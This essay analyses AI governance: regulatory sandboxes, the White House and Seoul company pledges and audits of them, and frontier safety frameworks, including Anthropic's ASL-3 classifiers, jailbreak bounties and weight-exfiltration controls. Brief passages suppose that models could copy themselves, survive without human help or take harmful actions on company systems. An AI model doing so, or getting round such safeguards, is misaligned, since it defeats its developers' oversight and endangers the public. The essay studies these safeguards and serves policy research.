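Cruz argues that many federal rules predate modern AI and block useful products for reasons unrelated to safety. He also argues that slow regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Under his proposal, companies would have to explain how they would control risks to health, safety and consumers, and would still have to obey every rule that the government had not waived.

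A good argument for some waivers is that a test cannot show what would happen without a rule if the rule stays in place. Utah had to relax its requirement that a doctor approve each prescription renewal to test whether an AI system could do it safely.

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the bill uses innovation as cover for "broad federal deregulation" and calls its mechanism unprecedented. The bill's design supports much of this concern. A test of one rule for one product could finish in a year or two, so a ten-year waiver looks more like a change in the law. By the end of those ten years, many competitors might have obtained the same waiver, and the rule would apply mainly to companies that had not requested one.

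The White House office's power to overrule agencies is also a problem. Congress gives an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration a duty to protect patients, and its staff know why a rule exists. The White House office has a broader interest in promoting technology. Agencies do sometimes defend their own rules too readily, as the bill's supporters can argue, but an independent reviewer with no interest in the industry's growth could correct that bias.

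A safer sandbox would cover one named rule, limit the number of people exposed, require the company to publish its results, and end automatically unless those results were good. Doctronic's test is narrow in scope but would still need a public comparison with ordinary care. The EU's protection from fines is more cautious than either approach because the company must still work toward meeting every duty.

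### Frontier developers supply the models

None of the participants named above is a frontier developer. In July 2026, Anthropic joined the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox as a supplier, giving firms in the second group access to its Claude models (Investment Week, *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox*, 2026). The participating firms were testing their own ideas, and the sandbox did not examine Anthropic's conduct as a developer.

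This determines which dangers a test can find. A bank that builds a customer assistant on Claude would check whether it gives bad advice about loans or reveals private information. The bank would have no reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a financial regulator would have little ability to judge the answer. Anthropic might learn about some faults from the firms and correct them, but that would improve only ordinary product safety.

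The July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office create its own sandbox, where frontier developers might be able to have their own systems tested. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the sandbox would cover systems under Article 75(1) of the Act. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. A new assistant that Google built on its own Gemini model could therefore qualify.

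But the AI Office does not have to open this sandbox, and no developer would have to enter it. Smaller companies would get priority. The draft rules for national sandboxes would exclude systems already on the market, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* adds that authorities could recover their costs from larger companies. A frontier developer can easily afford the fee, but it may see little benefit in letting a regulator slow down a launch.

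Even if a frontier developer entered a sandbox, the usual safeguards would do little against the most severe risks. A sandbox protects the public mainly by keeping the test small, so a faulty lending model with 200 customers can harm about 200 people. But if a model can help design a weapon, one of its 200 users may be enough to harm thousands, and refunds or a customer helpline would not remedy that harm.

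Some severe risks also arise before a product test would begin. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time someone could steal the model or it could take harmful actions on the company's systems. To address these risks, a regulator would need access during training and internal use, staff who could test for dangerous abilities, and the power to stop the developer from continuing. The AI Act's sandbox rules allow supervision during development, so a sandbox could in principle start early enough, but it would still depend on the developer volunteering the model it was most worried about.

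AI sandboxes are therefore better suited to addressing faults in particular uses, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan decision. These faults can cause serious harm, and the companies building these products often know less about the relevant law than frontier developers do.

### The EU's 2026 recommendation and the missing comparison

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, saw it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, though it looked like a modest exercise in coordination. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU legislation, the recommendation aims to give countries a shared framework in areas where EU law does not already provide for sandboxes. The AI Act already does so for AI, so its rules remain more important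 there.

The member states agreed on the recommendation in the Council on 4 December 2026. It asks them to set clear conditions on who can enter a sandbox, who is liable and how a product moves to the market after its test, and calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also offers guidance on collecting and analyzing results and encourages countries and the Commission to develop joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation is not binding, so it cannot impose a duty to evaluate.

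No one appears to have evaluated an AI sandbox against a comparison group. The annual reports that the AI Act requires can describe incidents and lessons without comparing participants with non-participants. The comparative study that The Regulatory Review cites in support of AI sandboxes is about fundraising in the FCA's financial sandbox. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* includes lessons from an independent evaluation. These can help the agency run the program better, but Phase 2 had only seven participants, too few to measure an effect on safety.

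To see why, suppose that each year 20 percent of comparable medical AI products have a serious safety problem. If the Airlock made no difference, the chance that all seven participants would get through a year without one is

0.8^7 ≈ 0.21.

The chance of a perfect record by luck alone is therefore about 20 percent. Adding the four products from the pilot lowers it to about 9 percent, but the evidence is still weak. The agency may also have chosen safer companies to begin with.

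Regulators could solve both problems over several years. The MHRA had 51 applicants for seven places. It could remove the unsuitable ones and choose among the rest by lottery, so that the companies it admitted and those that lost the draw would be similar on average. It could then follow both groups after launch and compare their rates of safety problems per patient. Countries using the same measures could pool their results and get an answer sooner, which is a practical reason to make the EU's joint guidance specific. A lottery would sometimes exclude the product that raised the most interesting legal question, so a regulator might reserve a few places for such cases and leave them out of the comparison.

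## 2023 and 2024: The White House and Seoul pledges by AI companies

Frontier developers have dealt with governments mainly through pledges rather than sandboxes. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House about how they would develop and release powerful AI models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Outside researchers have since checked whether the companies kept both pledges, mostly by reading what the companies published.

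### The eight White House commitments

Two of the commitments dealt with safety before release. Companies promised red-teaming, in which their own staff and outside experts attack a model to find its flaws. The tests had to cover weapons, cyberattacks, bias and whether a model could copy itself. They also promised to work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments.

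Two more pledges dealt with security. Companies would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run a copy. They would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The remaining four were meant to earn public trust. Companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

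The pledge left out some of the hardest decisions. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it did not specify how the results of red-teaming should affect a release. A company could find a serious flaw, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. The pledge also gave no guidance on when a company should release a model's weights for anyone to download, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the other signatories. The promise to mark AI-generated content did not cover text.

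Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

The scope changed between the first two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. If a company's best model was well behind GPT-4, a slightly better model would therefore fall under the September wording but not the July wording. Neither version covered models already on the market.

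The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Under 33/50, the EPA could compare each company's pledge with the toxic releases it had to report. No such record existed for AI companies, so they could judge their own compliance generously. Meta, for example, said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, without saying whether the program covered its AI systems.

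### How the 16 companies scored

The most thorough check of the pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledge's wording, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence; press reports and leaks did not count.

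The team scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 decisions. Two of the researchers made each decision separately and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the pledge was vague. For example, it committed companies to "protecting children" without specifying what they had to do.

OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent, or 52 percent in the published summary.

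Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, which was scored on three indicators worth one point each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two points, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none. The average score was therefore 17 percent, or 8 of 48 possible points. However, the study's text includes Palantir among the 11 companies with zero, while its tables show Palantir with full marks. Based on the tables, the average is 23 percent and ten companies earned no points.

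All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government, through its AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### How Apple got 13 percent

Apple's score shows how the method works.

| Commitment | Points available | Apple's points | What earned them |
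|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 0 | |
| Information sharing | 4 | 1 | Membership in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 0 | |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 0 | |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 0 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 1 | A description of its models' capabilities |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 2 | Papers on AI safety, and work on privacy |
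| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 0 | |
| Total | 30 | 4 | |

The score is 4 ÷ 30, or 13.3 percent.

Companies sometimes scored zero on commitments they had done some work on. Apple said it had red-teamed its models, but earned no point because it did not say which risks it had tested for. It had announced that it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so. Its bug bounty did not cover AI systems. Apple had also signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence, while the other companies had signed more than 15 months before it.

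Apple also lost points because it makes an image generator. Companies whose main models produce no sound or images automatically got all four points for the commitment to mark AI-generated content. Apple would have scored 27 percent if it had never built an image generator. Cohere, which makes text models, got four of its 13 points this way. If that commitment were left out of the scoring, Cohere's score would fall from 43 to 35 percent.

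Every indicator counts equally, so a company can earn up to seven points for thorough public reporting but only three for protecting its model weights from theft.

### Disclosure, not behavior

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point when they found its own published evidence that it had done something, and a zero when they did not find enough. A company could therefore score zero for something it had done. This matters most for security, because describing defenses in detail may help attackers. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero on weight security may have protected their models well in secret. But at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so companies can disclose something useful. Some of the companies also had few models of their own to protect.

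The study has no baseline from before the pledge. Its automated search covered anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. A practice a company adopted in March 2023 therefore counts the same as one adopted to keep the pledge.

Measuring the pledge's effect would also require scores from before the companies signed and scores for similar developers that did not sign. The earlier scores would be hard to reconstruct now because companies often take down old documents.

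Yes-or-no indicators also don't measure how well a company did something. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledge, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. One employee's account does not prove that the tests missed anything, but it shows that a company can earn a point for a test that some of its staff thought inadequate.

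Bug bounties have the same problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that a bounty could exclude many problems with models and still arguably satisfy it. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounties that did not cover jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI both points for rewarding reports of flaws. They may have read the promise more generously, or OpenAI may have widened its program later in 2024. They say they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for instance, earned the point on protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

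### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. These differences alone don't show that signing early or joining the Forum made companies more responsible.

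The two comparisons divide the companies in almost the same way, because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum and no other company in the study did. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, though one company is not enough to be sure.

Forum membership also raised scores directly, because it was enough to earn two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points, worth about 7 percentage points, explain part of the 33-percentage-point gap.

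Selection probably explains much of the rest. The White House began with the leading developers, and its July text used several of their models as the standard for what counted as powerful. A large developer that had a safety team and regularly published long technical reports would have earned many of the points without signing anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' ordinary business practices matched the commitments more closely. In Responsible Care, selection ran the other way, with dirtier companies joining.

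### What the Seoul commitments added

Between the two pledges, at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers made a vague promise to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for binding ones, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves."

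The Seoul pledge was easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, say how they would keep their models below them, and explain what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also had to explain what part, if any, outsiders would play in checking that they followed the framework.

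The companies also repeated the eight White House promises, calling them "best practices." Nine of the companies had already made those promises in Washington. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

The pledge still left companies ways to avoid its commitments. It covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company behind the leaders could argue that most of the promises did not yet apply to it. Companies could also withhold information that was commercially sensitive or might increase risk, and no one was assigned to judge whether they were right to. But the promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit had no such exception.

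### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20.

By March, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The December 2025 update still counted 12.

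| Companies | Signed | Had published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | 3 | 3 |
| Other original signatories | 13 | 7 |
| Joined in February 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in the first row. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the Seoul pledge as inspired by their existing frameworks. The pledge cannot have caused these companies to adopt a practice they already had, though it may have discouraged them from dropping it.

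The seven companies in the second row (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) are the best evidence that the pledge changed anything. Meta published its framework only days before the deadline, and no new frameworks appeared after March, which also suggests that the deadline mattered. But some of the seven might have published anyway because their main rivals had, or to prepare for the EU's AI Act. Nvidia and Magic are weaker evidence, since they signed so late that they may have joined because they already had a framework ready.

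The available non-signatories are a poor comparison group. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and had no published framework in June 2026. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese companies that did sign had published one by late 2025. Conditions in China may explain the missing frameworks better than the lack of a signature does.

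Some companies published a document without fulfilling the whole pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled the whole pledge, including Meta and xAI, which METR counts as having published. It gave no company a grade above B-minus, and six received an F.

METR also found gaps in the 12 frameworks it compared. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Cohere's framework did neither, although the pledge specifically addressed halting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation, and the median score was 18 percent.

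### What happened to companies that did not publish

Eight signatories had published no qualifying framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having none. Of the other two, IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

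The pledge contained no penalty, and these companies suffered mainly bad publicity. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026. Its reviewers ranked Mistral last of nine companies for safety overall. Z.ai came fifth, ahead of xAI, which had published a framework. Frameworks were only one part of these grades, but Z.ai's ranking suggests that lacking one did little harm to a company's reputation, even among safety experts.

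It did not stop either company from doing business. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a $7 billion valuation, according to CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI. Mistral launched its largest and most capable model that October. Poor publicity might still have made hiring or sales a little harder, but there is no sign that investors or customers insisted on a framework.

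Little was done to check whether the companies that had published frameworks followed them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta had implemented most of their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. At least for Anthropic, that assessment came from the company's own answer to a survey, much as Responsible Care's members graded themselves.

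### Practices the pledges may have started

The White House pledge may well have encouraged companies to form the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after signing the pledge, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Five days is too short to plan an industry association, so the companies must have been preparing it while they negotiated the pledge. But Ee and O'Brien suggest that the government's support could reassure companies worried that cooperating on safety would break antitrust law, the same worry that had held back the chemical makers.

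In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, attacks and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it said that members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what. This is some evidence that the companies changed what they do, though outsiders cannot tell whether any company fixed a flaw because a rival warned it.

Several companies also extended their bug bounties to cover AI. Google and Adobe expanded existing programs, and Anthropic widened its own to reward people who find jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. The White House pledge had specifically asked for this, and it might well have prompted companies that had never thought of their chatbots as part of their security programs. But companies also had their own reasons, since paying an outsider a small bounty to report a flaw can prevent an expensive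 and embarrassing failure.

The evidence on marking AI-generated images is more mixed. Amazon puts a digital watermark in every image from its Nova models, and Google's SynthID tool adds and detects watermarks. Both fit the pledge closely. But of the eight companies in Wang's study that make sound or image models, six help run a coalition that sets standards for recording where a file came from. The coalition was founded in 2021, two years before the White House pledges, and would have continued its work without them.

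Companies clearly earned other points for reasons that had little to do with the pledge. They described their models' capabilities because buyers wanted to know them. All 16 earned a point for joining the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, which is more a form of participation than a safety practice. Companies had barely begun some of the promised practices. The pledge specifically listed testing whether models could copy themselves, but Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do this. Meta replied that it checked for related cyber abilities.

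None of this evidence shows whether the pledges reduced harm. A bounty could lead a company to fix a flaw before criminals find it, and a watermark could expose a fake. To measure such effects, researchers would need to know how many flaws companies fixed because of the pledges, or how often signatories' images fooled people compared with other companies' images.

### Pledges as drafts of later rules

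Defenders of the pledges argue that their main benefit came later, when lawmakers could build on them. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments had let policymakers see early versions of possible rules in practice. A legislature that wants companies to plan for severe risks can read a dozen frameworks, see what some companies already do, and require the others to do the same. A company will also find it hard to call a duty impossible if it has already promised to do it voluntarily.

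Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, the Seoul pledge spread the practice, and California and the EU then wrote it into rules. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework. Both rules overlap enough with the companies' own frameworks that METR's December 2025 comparison sets passages from them side by side.

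Lawmakers might have written similar rules without the pledges, since they could have copied the three frameworks that existed before Seoul, and the EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021. The Seoul pledge probably made the copying easier by giving governments a shared outline and more examples to compare. The White House commitments probably influenced the rules less, because they contained few requirements precise enough for a lawmaker to copy.

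Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023 that the pledge could become either a basis for regulation or a way to block it. The pledges did not prevent regulation in California or the EU. It is harder to say whether they delayed it, because nobody knows what legislators would have done if the companies had refused to sign.

Legal requirements can also apply to companies that ignored the voluntary route. Mistral had not published its framework by June 2026, but it had signed the EU's code, so it must give one to the AI Office even if the public never sees it.

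## 2023 to 2025: Company safety frameworks and the first safeguards they triggered

Safety frameworks commit companies to more specific steps than the White House and Seoul pledges did. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that it could not show was below a capability threshold, and both added safeguards. That year, several companies released models without the safety reports that critics said they had promised, or published the reports late.

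### How a threshold leads to safeguards or a halt

Anthropic (2023) modeled the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on American biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a level of dangerous ability with the safeguards it requires. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2 and described what would place a later model in ASL-3.

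The policy dealt only with catastrophes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing one, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

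Anthropic promised to protect an ASL-3 model's weights against theft before continuing to train it. Experts would also have to try, and fail, to get dangerous help from the model before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, could use it. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

A model can gain abilities in the middle of training, so Anthropic planned to test it each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. (Effective compute measures the computing power used in training and also counts improvements in method.) Anthropic aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm early, at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make the model dangerous. Call the dangerous amount T. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below T/6, finds nothing, and tests again at

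4 × T/6 ≈ 0.67T.

The alarm still comes before the model reaches T, but this works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily with compute and testers can get the model to show everything it can do.

If a test triggered an alarm before the ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could resume without the new security if it decided the test had been too sensitive, but it first had to write new tests and amend the policy. The commitment to pause therefore depended partly on Anthropic's judgment of its own tests.

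OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would rate each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

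Suppose a model could help anyone who had taken an introductory biology course make a known biological weapon. Without safeguards, OpenAI would rate its risk as high. If OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests and limited access to trusted users, the rating might fall to medium and OpenAI could release it. If the safeguards did not work, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it.

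OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI stopped assessing its models for persuasion before release. OpenAI also said it would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some experts praised OpenAI for being open about how it would decide, while others were alarmed.

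### Who decides

Both companies gave staff the job of watching for danger and gave their boards some control.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports on the risks or safeguards | A Responsible Scaling Officer, every quarter | The Preparedness team, every month |
| Who receives the reports | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board | The Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board |
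| Who decides about a dangerous model | The chief executive, security chief and others meet to consider deleting a model that has already passed the next level | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names |
| What the board can do | Approve or reject changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust | Reverse the leaders' decisions |

Under the earlier version of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend safeguards but not require them, and OpenAI's leaders could make decisions without the group. Under the 2025 version, the leaders still approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI (2025) says the committee was established in May 2024.

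The people deciding whether a model is too dangerous are therefore also responsible for the company's sales and competitive position. OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results, but its own advisory group would decide how often. No regulator or auditor could stop a release under either framework, whereas INPO could refer a badly run nuclear plant to an agency with the power to close it.

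### Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than earlier models on tests related to biological weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. The threshold for the safeguards concerned significant help to people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it, though it had not established this.

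The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that screen users' messages and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on many requests, because making a weapon takes many steps over a long time.

Anthropic also set up slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some scientists, could apply for exemptions from certain blocks after a check on their organization.

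Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers block software that is not on an approved list.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out would take nearly 12 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and hoped to make them this restrictive eventually.

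Anthropic described the burden of the safeguards mostly in general terms. The classifiers added a "moderate" amount of computing to normal operation and sometimes blocked harmless requests. About 5.2 percent of employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range that Anthropic had anticipated in its policy. Anthropic (2026) later called the burden on the company "reasonable."

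### How much of this the policy caused

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards. In the same review, which accompanied a revision of the policy, the company also admits that other hopes for the policy were not met. Still, it has an interest in crediting its own policy, so the documents provide better evidence.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for classifiers or similar tools to detect catastrophic misuse, long sessions with expert testers, quick fixes when someone found a jailbreak, and special access for vetted users. Twenty months later, Anthropic had put versions of all of these into effect. Because the plan came first, the company cannot have invented it afterwards to explain work it was doing for other reasons.

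The policy also affected when safeguards were applied. By 2025 it required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so uncertainty was enough to trigger them. This mattered a great deal because the evidence of danger was unclear. Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them was not strong evidence of real danger. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, and its results were also ambiguous. If the policy had required proof of danger, the safeguards might still not have been triggered.

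Anthropic would probably have done much of the security work without the policy. It acknowledges that many of the controls are standard at other security-conscious companies. In July 2023, two months before it published the policy, it had discussed two-person approval for access to model weights and had promised the White House to protect them. The weights are also among the company's most valuable assets.

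The bioweapon classifiers are harder to explain without the policy. They use computing power, annoy some paying customers and address a harm that has not happened. Anthropic might still have built something similar because it feared a scandal or a lawsuit, or because its leaders were already worried enough about catastrophic risk to write the policy. The possibility that the same worry led to both the policy and the classifiers is a selection effect within a single company, and no comparison group can remove it. Most likely, the policy determined when the classifiers arrived and how thorough they were, but the concern behind them came before it.

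Anthropic also controlled the standard it had to meet. In 2023 it promised security that even states could not defeat "without significant expense." The version of the policy in force in May 2025 excluded two groups from the threats Anthropic had to defend against: state-sponsored programs that specifically targeted the company, and sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that version to 14 May, eight days before the activation. Anthropic added real protections, but they met a narrower standard than the one it announced in 2023.

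It is clearer that the safeguards changed practice than that they reduced risk. Testers found it harder to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the few potentially effective jailbreaks they found. Nobody knows how many people tried to use Claude to make a weapon, or how many would have succeeded without the classifiers.

### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI took a similar step about two months later, in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the product as having High biological and chemical capability and activated the safeguards for that level. It did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological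 dangers, praised the decision to act without proof.

Anthropic (2026) lists the spread of frameworks and bioweapon classifiers among its policy's successes. There is good evidence that the policy influenced other companies' frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 document acknowledges responsible scaling policies, and the 2025 version notes in a footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

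The evidence that Anthropic caused OpenAI's safeguards is weaker. OpenAI's framework had required such measures since 2023, and in April 2025, five weeks before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, OpenAI wrote that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. The two companies' models were improving at about the same time, so both could have reached their thresholds within months of each other without any copying. Anthropic's example may still have made it harder for OpenAI to release its agent without comparable protection.

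xAI's experience shows how easily a company can avoid this sequence. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability. The final framework came out in August without them.

### What SaferAI's grades measure

For SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues carried out the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. They scored the 12 frameworks published by signatories of the Seoul pledge on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and organizing the company to manage them. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest standard.

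| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and disclosed this.

These scores are low partly because the criteria come from older industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had written down. It would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18, so a typical company could improve its framework a great deal by copying its competitors.

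The gap was widest in how companies organized risk management. Only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Both arrangements are ordinary in banks and require no scientific breakthrough. All 12 companies also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Unless a company states this, outsiders cannot tell whether its thresholds are strict or lax.

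The study graded companies' written promises, not their conduct. Stelling and colleagues reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a report on a single model may describe something the company did only once. Some companies also publish far more than others, so counting everything would favor the large ones. As a result, a careless company with a detailed framework can outscore a careful one with a vague framework. A company can also get credit for a threshold it has set too high to matter.

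In this study, for example, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because it made more explicit commitments about modeling threats and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

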